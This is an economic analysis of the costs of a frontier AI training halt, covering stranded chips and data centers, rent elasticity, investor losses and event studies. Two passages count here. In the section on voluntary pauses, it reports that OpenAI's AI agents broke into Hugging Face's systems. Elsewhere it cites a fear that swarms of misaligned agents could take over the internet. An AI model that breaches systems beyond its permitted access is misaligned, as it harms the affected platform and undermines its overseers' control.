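# Who bears the costs of halting frontier AI development, and how they could be compensated

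## What a halt would stop, and where its costs begin

A *frontier training halt* is a proposed policy under which governments would forbid anyone, temporarily or indefinitely, to train artificial intelligence models above an agreed level of computation or capability. Existing models may stay in use. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time; in late 2026 the leading ones come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most supporters of a halt want time to learn how to control such systems before someone builds stronger ones. Opponents point to the benefits society would forgo and to rivals who might not stop. A halt would also take income from people who bought chips, built data centers, lent money or accepted jobs because they expected training to continue. How much they would lose depends on which activities the halt covers.

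### Training, inference and data centers

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. After each batch, software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts text a little better. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful assistants. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model for its users. Training costs money before a model earns anything, while inference costs money each time someone uses the model and usually brings in revenue at the same time.

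Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 of them a second, and a training run might achieve half of that. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy 20,000 chips for about four months:

10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

On 16 chips, the same run would take almost 400 years. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together, with fast links between them and a lot of power and cooling. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* compares the largest data centers to small cities and says each one draws as much electricity as a power plant produces.

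The same chips can usually both train models and serve customers, so a chip that may no longer train still has a use, which matters a good deal for the cost of a halt. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates such a shift with an invented company. Under restraint, the share of its computing used for research to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. These figures are only examples, but they show how much computing might have to be put to another use. Real figures should become easier to get, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories disclose three things, one of which is how a company divides its computing.

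### Three versions of restraint

Under the mildest version, companies would slow down but keep training models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, on democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and on their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and sketched legislation that would slow it instead.

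Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior match what people intend), according to a passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company would extend the delay if necessary. It had also paused model launches and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

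Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used his colleagues' model to estimate that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thought the model slightly understated the effect. Both can be right, because a company can give up a good part of its lead over competitors while the field as a whole barely slows.

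A more demanding version is the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. According to *Executive summary*, a Substack digest of the plan, the deal begins with a worldwide halt to new training runs, probably monitored so that chips can only run inference. Training resumes after a long negotiation.

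After the opening pause, the AI industry is largely regulated rather than closed. Inspectors trace 98.5% of the world's AI chips, by the planners' estimate, and governments move them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. Astral Codex Ten explains that existing companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise together. Companies must also publish their AI research, which allows dozens of others to catch up. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause development again, when AI is around the level of the most brilliant humans.

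Meanwhile the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth in total computing power at about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, or ten thousandfold altogether. Forethought warns that if the deal collapsed, all that hardware would make an uncontrolled acceleration much faster. Chipmakers, however, would benefit from extraordinarily large orders. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch note prefers a variant that tolerates progress in algorithms but heavily restricts the supply of computing power, which would make chipmakers the main losers instead.

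The strictest of the three comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban all training runs above 10^24 operations, potentially for decades. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using today's AI. The limit is low enough that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the frontier even in 2025, could not lawfully repeat its training run, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would make the models trained within the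 limit more capable each year.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists a separate ban on post-training, the further training of an already pretrained model, above 10^23 operations. Companies could therefore keep selling their current models but update them only modestly. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. At half of peak speed, 16 such chips need two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. Data centers would stay in private hands, and the draft lists giving up hardware only as a possible penalty for a confirmed violation. But chip factories, and any data center whose work inspectors cannot verify, would have to accept monitoring or close. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

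That verification rule could be the most expensive part of the treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is no expert, judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready. A treaty signed today would therefore probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools are ready. If he is right, a halt that formally permits inference could still stop much of it for a time, which would hurt ordinary users and reduce the revenue that pays the industry's debts.

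Who bears the costs also depends on what the halt limits. A limit on operations most affects the owners of the largest clusters and leaves some reward for better methods, whereas a limit on capability removes the advantage of both large clusters and better methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worried that this meant clusters too small for inspectors to notice might soon be able to train dangerous models. Regulators who shared the worry would have to lower the limit or watch smaller clusters, and either would spread the costs to more owners. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

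### Four ideas about cost

*Stranded value* is what an asset would have been worth without the halt, minus its worth in its best permitted use. Suppose a city bans diesel vans, and a plumber's van would otherwise have sold for $20,000. A farmer outside the city offers $14,000. The plumber's stranded value is $6,000 rather than $20,000, because the van still has a lawful use. Under a training halt, an AI chip's best permitted use would be inference.

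A *real cost* is output or resources that society loses altogether. When a town closes a bridge, drivers spend extra hours and fuel on the detour, and nobody else receives those hours. Idle data centers and delays to useful discoveries are also real costs.

A *transfer* is one party's loss that is another's gain. If one of two bakeries on a street has to close, its customers go to the other, and so does much of the lost profit. Plan A's rule that companies publish their research is partly a transfer, because the leaders lose an advantage that their followers gain. The same is true of a delay by one company that lets its competitors catch up.

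*Incidence* means who finally bears a loss after prices, contracts and taxes have passed it on. Suppose a city taxes landlords $100 a month for each apartment and rents then rise by $60. The landlord pays the tax, but the tenant bears 60% of it through higher rent. After a halt, a cloud company whose customer has signed a ten-year lease may lose nothing at first, because the customer keeps paying for chips it can no longer use as planned. The loss falls on the cloud company if the customer goes bankrupt.

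These distinctions guard against two errors in adding up costs. Summing every private loss overstates the cost to society, because the sum includes transfers. Someone might also count the same loss more than once, since it can appear in several sets of accounts. If a data center loses $100 million in value, its lender might bear $30 million and its shareholders $70 million, but the total loss is still $100 million.

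### Compared with what?

A before-and-after comparison gives the wrong answer, because chips age and markets move whether or not anyone halts anything. The right comparison is between two worlds at the same date:

loss = value without the halt − value with the halt

Suppose a chip bought for $30,000 would be worth $18,000 after two years without a halt, but is worth $10,000 with one. The halt cost its owner $8,000, and ordinary aging accounts for the other $12,000 of the decline. Comparing only the chip's values before and after the halt would overstate the loss. The same comparison can also understate a loss. A company whose value rises from $100 million to $110 million during a halt has still lost $40 million if it would otherwise have reached $150 million.

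The comparison should also count the spending that a halt avoids. A developer that planned to spend $10 billion on a new model and earn $12 billion from it loses $2 billion if the halt comes before it has spent anything. If the halt comes after it has spent the $10 billion, it loses the full $12 billion, minus whatever it can recover by using the chips for other work. A halt with advance warning therefore costs less than a sudden one for companies that believe the warning.

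AI companies also sometimes pause training without being required to. OpenAI paused its own model training in 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A law forbidding training during those weeks would have cost the company little. Even the cost of a voluntary delay is hard to estimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway, in which case the six weeks would have cost it almost nothing. Outsiders cannot easily tell, and a company seeking compensation would have an incentive to overstate the plans it had abandoned.

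The baseline also depends on how dangerous the appraiser thinks AI is. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion if all went well and nothing after a disaster. Without a halt, its expected value is $90 billion to an appraiser who gives the disaster a 10% chance, $100 billion to one who sees no such danger, and very little to one who expects catastrophe. People who disagree about whether to halt will therefore also disagree about what a halt would cost, even if they use the same accounts.

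The losses begin with developers, who stop renting or buying chips for training, and spread to the companies that supply, finance and house them. Most groups also have something to gain, depending on the version of the halt.

| Group | How it may lose | How it may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Fewer orders; closure of factories that refuse monitoring | More orders if, as in Plan A, computing keeps growing |
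| Cloud companies | Lower rents, idle data centers | Growing demand for inference |
| AI developers | No new models to sell; published research | Less spending on training; a chance for followers to catch up |
| Lenders | Missed payments, weaker collateral | Less risk from borrowers who would have overbuilt |
| Workers | Jobs in research, construction and chip making | Slower replacement of human work by AI |
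| Host regions | Tax revenue and building projects | Less strain on land, water and power |
| Users | Later improvements; interrupted service if data centers close | Cheaper inference if training chips switch to it |

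## Data centers and chips: how much value a halt would destroy

Most of the money spent on AI goes to chips, the buildings that house them and the lines that bring in power. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a data center campus that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, at about $41 billion. That matches the estimate for a campus a fifth of the size, which scales up to $11 billion for the building, $2 billion for extra power infrastructure and $28 billion for computing equipment. About two-thirds of the money goes into equipment that ages within years, and the rest into structures that can last for decades.

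The largest hyperscalers (very large cloud companies), Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Planned American projects would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put American railroad investment at 2.4% of GDP a year from 1865 to 1890, and the telecom boom around 2000 at 0.8%. Most of the $10.3 trillion has not yet been spent, so a halt would affect many of these projects before anyone had paid for the chips.

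### How much computing goes to training

The loss depends first on how much computing a halt would free up. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, splits OpenAI's 2025 computing about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes experiments and training runs. R&D took a larger share in 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, which puts R&D at 69% of the total.

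Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up 60% of the total. It derived the inference figure from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. More recent accounts don't show the split. Sacra, a market research firm, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense, but that expense includes other computing as well as the cost of serving customers.

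Epoch AI found that the final training runs that produce released models used only a small part of R&D computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments used most of the rest. A halt that limited only the size of a single run might therefore leave most experiments lawful, though companies would have less reason to run them if they could never train the model the experiments were for. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty would free many more chips than a limit on run size alone.

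Frontier training uses a smaller share of the world's AI computing than of the leading laboratories' own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If all five split their computing between R&D and other uses as OpenAI did, their R&D used less than a quarter of the world total. Much of the rest probably runs the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts, the models of smaller companies, and openly available models. The estimate for R&D may already be out of date, since Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to add computing faster than the rest of the world in 2026.

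### What each kind of asset would keep

An installed chip's value after a halt depends on what inference customers will pay and on how many working years it has left. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates that a GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual type of AI chip) physically lasts seven to nine years. Companies assume six years in their accounts, and skeptics say three. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, for reasons other than failure. On one research cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1% of their A100 and H100 chips a year. Zeoli adds that a chip earns most of its money early, which companies' accounts do not reflect.

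Rental prices have so far supported the longer estimates. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, although most observers before late 2025 expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI chips), has signed contracts for A100 chips into 2029.

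In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) estimated that the newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November. Some chips have gained value with age. HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* ("The GPU no longer depreciates but appreciates", 2026) cites Silicon Data figures showing that B200s resell for 158% of their original price. An index from Barkr, which adjusts for chip quality, put resale prices in March 2026 18% above their July 2024 level. But all these prices come from a market in which developers are still buying computing for training, so they show what chips are worth without a halt.

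Data center buildings close to users would keep more of their value than remote ones. Training can take place far from any city, and developers have often built wherever they could get power. Inference for chatbots and other quick services works better close to users, so a remote campus would be less suited to it. The added delay of a fraction of a second matters little when an AI agent spends an hour on a task. The power connection may hold its value best, because another data center, or perhaps a factory, could use it. Van Nieuwerburgh describes access to electricity as the main constraint on large training sites, and permits and grid capacity can take years to secure.

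A half-built data center is worth either its finished value minus the cost of finishing it or its sale price as it stands, whichever is higher. Suppose a company has spent $12 billion of a $41 billion budget, and the remaining $29 billion is mostly for chips. Without a halt, the finished campus would be worth $46 billion, so the project is worth $17 billion today. With a halt, the finished campus would be worth only $32 billion, so the project would be worth $3 billion if the company finished it. If another buyer offers $7 billion for the shell and its power connection, the company should sell. Its project has then fallen in value from $17 billion to $7 billion, a loss of $10 billion, which is less than the company had spent and far less than the budget.

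Canceling orders need not destroy much value if the supplier hasn't started building. Both sides lose the profit they expected, but the steel, chips and labor stay free for other uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, most of it probably for equipment and buildings that don't exist yet. Canceling the rental of a finished data center only moves the loss to its owner. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes Anthropic's agreement to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side may cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion in further rent, and SpaceX would have to find another customer in a market weakened by the halt.

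### How far rents would fall

A simple model shows how weak that market might become. Suppose the world has a fixed stock of chips with total computing power of 1. Training uses a share s and inference uses 1 − s. A halt cuts training by a fraction x, which leaves s(1 − x) in training. To keep all the chips in use, owners need inference customers for the remaining 1 − s(1 − x), and they can attract more customers only by lowering the rent.

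How much lower depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% drop in price raises use by about 1%, and with an elasticity of 2, by about 2%. If the rent changes from p₀ to p, inference customers want (1 − s)(p ÷ p₀)^(−e). The rent stops falling when they want exactly what is available:

(1 − s)(p ÷ p₀)^(−e) = 1 − s(1 − x)

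Solving for the new rent as a share of the old one gives:

p ÷ p₀ = [(1 − s) ÷ (1 − s(1 − x))]^(1/e)

Suppose training takes half of all computing and a halt cuts it by 90%. The fraction in brackets is then 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or 0.526. With an elasticity of 1, rents fall by about 47%, and with an elasticity of 2 by about 27%. The 90% is an assumption from a Bayesian Investor blog post that models a two-year international pause.

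In the model, owners accept a low rent rather than switch their chips off. That is a safe assumption at today's prices. An H100 with its share of servers and networking draws about 1.45 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about 12 cents of electricity an hour, so its owner would do better to rent it out even at half of $2.74 an hour.

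The elasticity is much harder to estimate. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives figures from Vercel, a software company through which developers use Claude. In July, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) rose by 59% and spending by 37%, which implies that the price per token fell by about 14%. If the lower price caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity is about 3. But use was growing anyway, so customers' response to price alone was probably weaker.

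MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think AI developers should spend less on training and concentrate on inference, because inference brings in the revenue. But they also say that businesses are becoming careful about their AI bills and moving to cheaper models, and that Goldman Sachs has barred non-engineers from its advanced AI tools. If such caution spreads, the elasticity could be below 1 and rents would fall further.

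For now, customers want more inference than the industry can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. After a halt, rents might therefore climb back to today's level fairly soon. Owners would still lose money, because rents would have risen further without the halt.

### A one-gigawatt campus

Take a one-gigawatt campus with $28 billion of equipment, two years into a five-year life. If the equipment loses value evenly, three-fifths remains:

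$28 billion × 3/5 = $16.8 billion

If its value then falls in line with rents, the halt costs the owner about $8 billion with an elasticity of 1, or $4.6 billion with an elasticity of 2. Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

| Training's share of computing | Cut in training | Loss if e = 0.5 | Loss if e = 1 | Loss if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $12.1 billion (72%) | $8.0 billion (47%) | $4.6 billion (27%) |
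| 25% | 90% | $6.9 billion (41%) | $3.9 billion (23%) | $2.1 billion (12%) |
| 50% | 20% | $5.1 billion (31%) | $2.8 billion (17%) | $1.5 billion (9%) |

A 50% share fits the leading laboratories, and 25% is closer to the whole market. Because chips can move between customers, the market-wide share is probably the better guide to rents, unless the newest chips and largest campuses form a separate market. The bottom row represents a halt that stops the final training runs but lets most experiments continue.

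The loss also depends on how long chips last. A halt would destroy less value if they age quickly, as some skeptics expect. If the equipment lasts only three years, $9.3 billion of its value remains after two, and a 47% drop costs $4.4 billion. If it lasts eight years, $21 billion remains after two, and the same drop costs almost $10 billion.

The example understates the loss in some respects. Rent has to cover electricity, repairs and staff before it pays for the chips. If these costs take 20% of the old rent and don't fall, a 47% drop in rent removes 59% of what is left to pay for the chips, and the loss rises from $8 billion to about $10 billion. A remote site would also lose part of the $13 billion spent on the building and power connection, which the example leaves out. These figures apply only if inference continues. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing and ordered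 the campus to shut down, each idle year would cost about $5.6 billion in equipment value alone.

The estimated loss could also be much too large because the model holds the stock of chips fixed, while companies actually add to it quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. After a halt, companies would order fewer new chips, and the market would tighten again.

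Suppose capacity would have grown from 1 unit to 2.6 within a year. If training would have used half of that capacity and a halt cut training by 90%, customers would want only 55% of the 2.6 units, or 1.43, at the rents they would have paid without the halt. Rents would return to that level if new installations fell from 1.6 units to 0.43, a cut of about 73%. If rents recovered steadily over that year, the campus owner would lose about $1.3 billion instead of $8 billion, and most of the loss would fall on the chip makers. The speed of the recovery depends on how many orders buyers can cancel.

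The percentages in the table also give a very rough total for the industry. If two-thirds of the hyperscalers' spending ($400 billion in 2025 and $800 billion in 2026) bought AI equipment with a five-year life, about $670 billion of value would remain at the end of 2026. With a 90% cut in training and an elasticity between 1 and 2, a halt would remove between $80 billion and $320 billion of it. This estimate omits the neoclouds, Chinese companies and everything bought before 2025, but counts ordinary servers and warehouses as AI equipment.

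### Cheaper computing as a gain to users

Much of what owners lose in rent, their customers save. With half of all computing in training and an elasticity of 1, owners lose 47 cents of every dollar of rent they used to collect. Inference customers gain because they pay less for the computing they already used, and because some uses that were too expensive become worthwhile. Adding up both gains along the demand curve gives:

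(1 − s) × ln(p₀ ÷ p) = 0.5 × ln(1 ÷ 0.526) = 0.32

Customers thus gain 32 cents for every 47 cents that owners lose. Of the $8 billion lost on the campus, about $5.4 billion is a transfer to inference customers, and another $0.4 billion goes to developers doing training that is still lawful. The remaining $2.2 billion is a real cost, because some chips now do work that is worth less to anyone than the old rent. With an elasticity of 2, customers recover a similar share, about $3.2 billion of the owner's $4.6 billion loss.

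The $2.2 billion is based on chip rents, so it leaves out part of the cost to society. Developers expected some training runs to be worth far more than the rent, and the public would have shared in both the benefits and the dangers of the resulting models.

Cheaper computing would first benefit the companies that rent chips to serve AI models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Lower rents would therefore offset some of the loss from giving up their new models, at least once they could renegotiate their leases. How much of the saving reached people who pay for a chatbot or a coding tool would depend on competition.

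### Losses that would come without a halt

Some of this equipment may lose its value even without a halt. Gartner (2026), a business and technology research firm, estimated in October that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030 if companies keep investing at their current pace. An impairment is a write-down that a company makes when an asset can no longer earn back its recorded value.

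Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner expects AI infrastructure spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover this spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion, a gap also reported in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

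The assets can have considerable value even if the gap is large. For example, a data center might return 6% a year when investors wanted 12%. Revenue could also beat the forecast. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz called a slowdown.

Judging by prices that same autumn, however, chips were scarce. HardverFokusz.hu puts the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing at $40 billion a year, almost enough to pay for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus in one year. Rental prices give a similar figure. A gigawatt can power about 400,000 B200-generation chips, which would bring in $33 billion a year at $9.52 an hour each if customers rented all of them all the time. Gartner could still be right, because the scarcity of 2026 could give way to a plentiful supply by 2030.

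The campus owner's loss depends more on the baseline, meaning what the equipment would have been worth without a halt, than on whether the elasticity is 1 or 2. With rents down 47%, the loss is $8 billion if the equipment would have kept its $16.8 billion book value. If its value had followed the B200 to 158% of the original price, the equipment would have been worth $44 billion without the halt, and the loss would be $21 billion. If a glut would have cut the book value in half, the loss would be only $4 billion. In the glut, an owner who compared the old book value with the value after the halt would claim $12.4 billion, about three times the loss the halt caused. A government buying back the chips would have to choose among the same three values.

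A halt could even spare investors some losses by discouraging part of the $6 trillion that companies plan to spend from 2027. If Gartner is right, much of that spending will not earn an adequate return. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a similar argument from the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks local opposition to data centers might protect AI companies from their own overspending.

That opposition also lowers the baseline for unbuilt sites. In the November 2026 elections, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate suggesting that half of the proposed additions in the United States are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. If voters had already rejected a company's project, a halt would cause the company no further loss on that site.

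## Share prices: what investors would lose

A halt would strand chips and buildings worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but shareholders could lose trillions. This is because share prices also reflect the profits investors expect from models nobody has trained yet.

### Profits from future models

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. Investors value a later profit less than an earlier one, because money received sooner can earn a return in the meantime. At a required return of 10% a year, a profit of $10 billion is worth $9.1 billion today if it arrives in one year and $7.5 billion if it arrives in three.

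Suppose an AI developer's current models will earn $10 billion a year in profit for three years, until better ones replace them. Those profits are worth about $25 billion today. If the whole company is worth $100 billion, the other $75 billion is what investors expect from models it has yet to train. Shareholders might lose less than that in a halt, because no better models would replace the current ones. If the current models kept earning the same profit for six years, they would be worth $44 billion today, and shareholders would lose $56 billion rather than $75 billion.

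The same goes for suppliers. Nvidia's share price includes profits on chips that customers would buy for training runs years from now.

### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor worried about his own holdings, published an estimate of these losses in May 2026. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development from the start of 2028 until 2030. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. Training then resumes under regulation that halves the rate of progress. Without the pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040, and interest rates would reach about 11% in 2029, compared with 7% under the pause.

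| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Makers of AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 28% | 18% |

McCluskey uses the total to represent the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The total falls by 27.8% at first. He expects investors to overreact for a while, partly because lenders who accepted shares as security would demand more collateral, forcing some owners to sell. Of the $20 trillion lost, $7.3 trillion returns within a year. More than half of the recovery comes from companies outside AI, which benefit from lower interest rates. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, so a company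 sure to earn $1 billion a year forever would be worth about $9 billion at an interest rate of 11% and $14 billion at 7%.

McCluskey also varied six of his assumptions, mostly one at a time:

| Assumption | Low and high settings | Fall in the S&P 500 | Fall in hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role in economic growth | One technology among several; dominant | 22.5%; 31.8% | 26.8%; 40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs | 25%; 80% | 22.2%; 31.2% | 26.3%; 38.9% |
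| Loss of progress to regulation after the pause | 25%; 70% | 24.5%; 30.3% | 29.5%; 37.7% |
| Yearly growth in computing | 40%; 80% | 24.1%; 30.8% | 29.0%; 38.4% |
| Length of the pause | One year; four years | 27.5%; 29.6% | 33.7%; 36.7% |
| Easy tasks left for AI to take on | Few; many | 27.1%; 28.4% | 33.2%; 34.9% |

The S&P 500 falls by 18.9% if the first two assumptions are both at their low settings, and by 35.9% if both are at their high settings.

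The length of the pause barely affects the modeled loss, because most of that loss comes long after the pause ends. In the model, AI companies' annual revenue reaches $201 trillion by 2040 without a pause and $26 trillion with one. Discounted at 11% a year, the revenue lost in 2028 and 2029 makes up less than 1% of the total lost through 2040, while the last five years account for about four-fifths.

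If companies instead returned to full speed and every later profit arrived late, the loss would depend heavily on how long the halt lasted. At an 11% discount rate, a one-year delay would reduce the value of those profits by 10%, and a four-year delay by 34%. McCluskey's result is therefore mostly an estimate of what lasting regulation would cost shareholders. A short halt that investors believed would end on time should cost them much less.

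### How much depends on 30% growth

An economy growing at 30% a year doubles every two years and eight months. If growth rose steadily from 3% in 2027 to 30% in 2040, the economy would be about eight times its 2027 size by the end of that period. By contrast, MacCarthy and Klaus cite a Bank of England estimate that AI has added only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth since early 2024. But that estimate measures past effects and is little guide to what much stronger systems might do in the 2030s.

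The 30% figure is McCluskey's guess at what investors would believe in 2028, not his own forecast, and their beliefs set share prices. None of his six tests changes it directly, so I tried a slower path in which AI revenue would grow by 20% a year from 2027 without a pause, instead of the 40% to 63% in his model. With a pause, revenue would stay flat in 2028 and then grow by 13% a year, which is about the same proportional slowdown as his. The discounted revenue lost through 2040 would be about $10 trillion (44% of the total), compared with $175 trillion (81%) in his model. AI shares might then fall roughly half as far as in his table.

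The percentages also can't follow directly from the revenue forecasts. The model's summary converts the lost revenue into an "implied" loss of $840 trillion for AI companies, more than eleven times the combined value of all the companies in the table. The percentages are best treated as an informed guess.

The estimate could also be too low. McCluskey assumes that investment picks up again after the pause, but it may not. Lenders finance a data center partly because they expect someone to refinance it later, and chip factories expand because they expect the data centers to be built. After a two-year stop, some factories would have closed, engineers would have taken other work and lenders would be wary after their losses. If confidence never returned, investors would not recover the $7.3 trillion. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite took 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000, even though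 use of the internet kept growing.

CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reports that some on Wall Street had a similar worry after the November 2026 elections, that the backlash against data centers could reduce AI investment and slow the whole economy. MacCarthy and Klaus, who think developers overspend on training, would welcome a slowdown in AI investment. The shortage of computing for inference suggests that some investment would resume anyway. But an investor who expects the boom to end permanently has good reason to expect heavier losses than McCluskey does, at least for chip makers.

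### What price movements can reveal

Economists often estimate the cost of a policy from how share prices respond to news about it, a method called an event study. The difficulty is that investors may have expected the policy already. Let N be a share's price if a halt were impossible, L the fraction of that price a halt would destroy, and q the probability that investors give to a halt. Then:

price = N × (1 − qL)

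If the government enacts the halt, the price falls to N × (1 − L). The fall on that day is:

N × (1 − qL) − N × (1 − L) = (1 − q) × NL

The market price therefore falls by only a fraction 1 − q of the full loss, NL, because investors had already priced in the rest. News that raises the probability of a halt by d cuts the price by d × NL.

Suppose a chip share would trade at $100 with no risk of a halt and would lose 56% of that value under one. If investors think a halt has a 10% chance, the share trades at $94.40. Enacting the halt would then lower the price to $44, a fall of $50.40 rather than $56. News that raised the chance from 10% to 15% would lower the price by $2.80.

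### September 14, 2026

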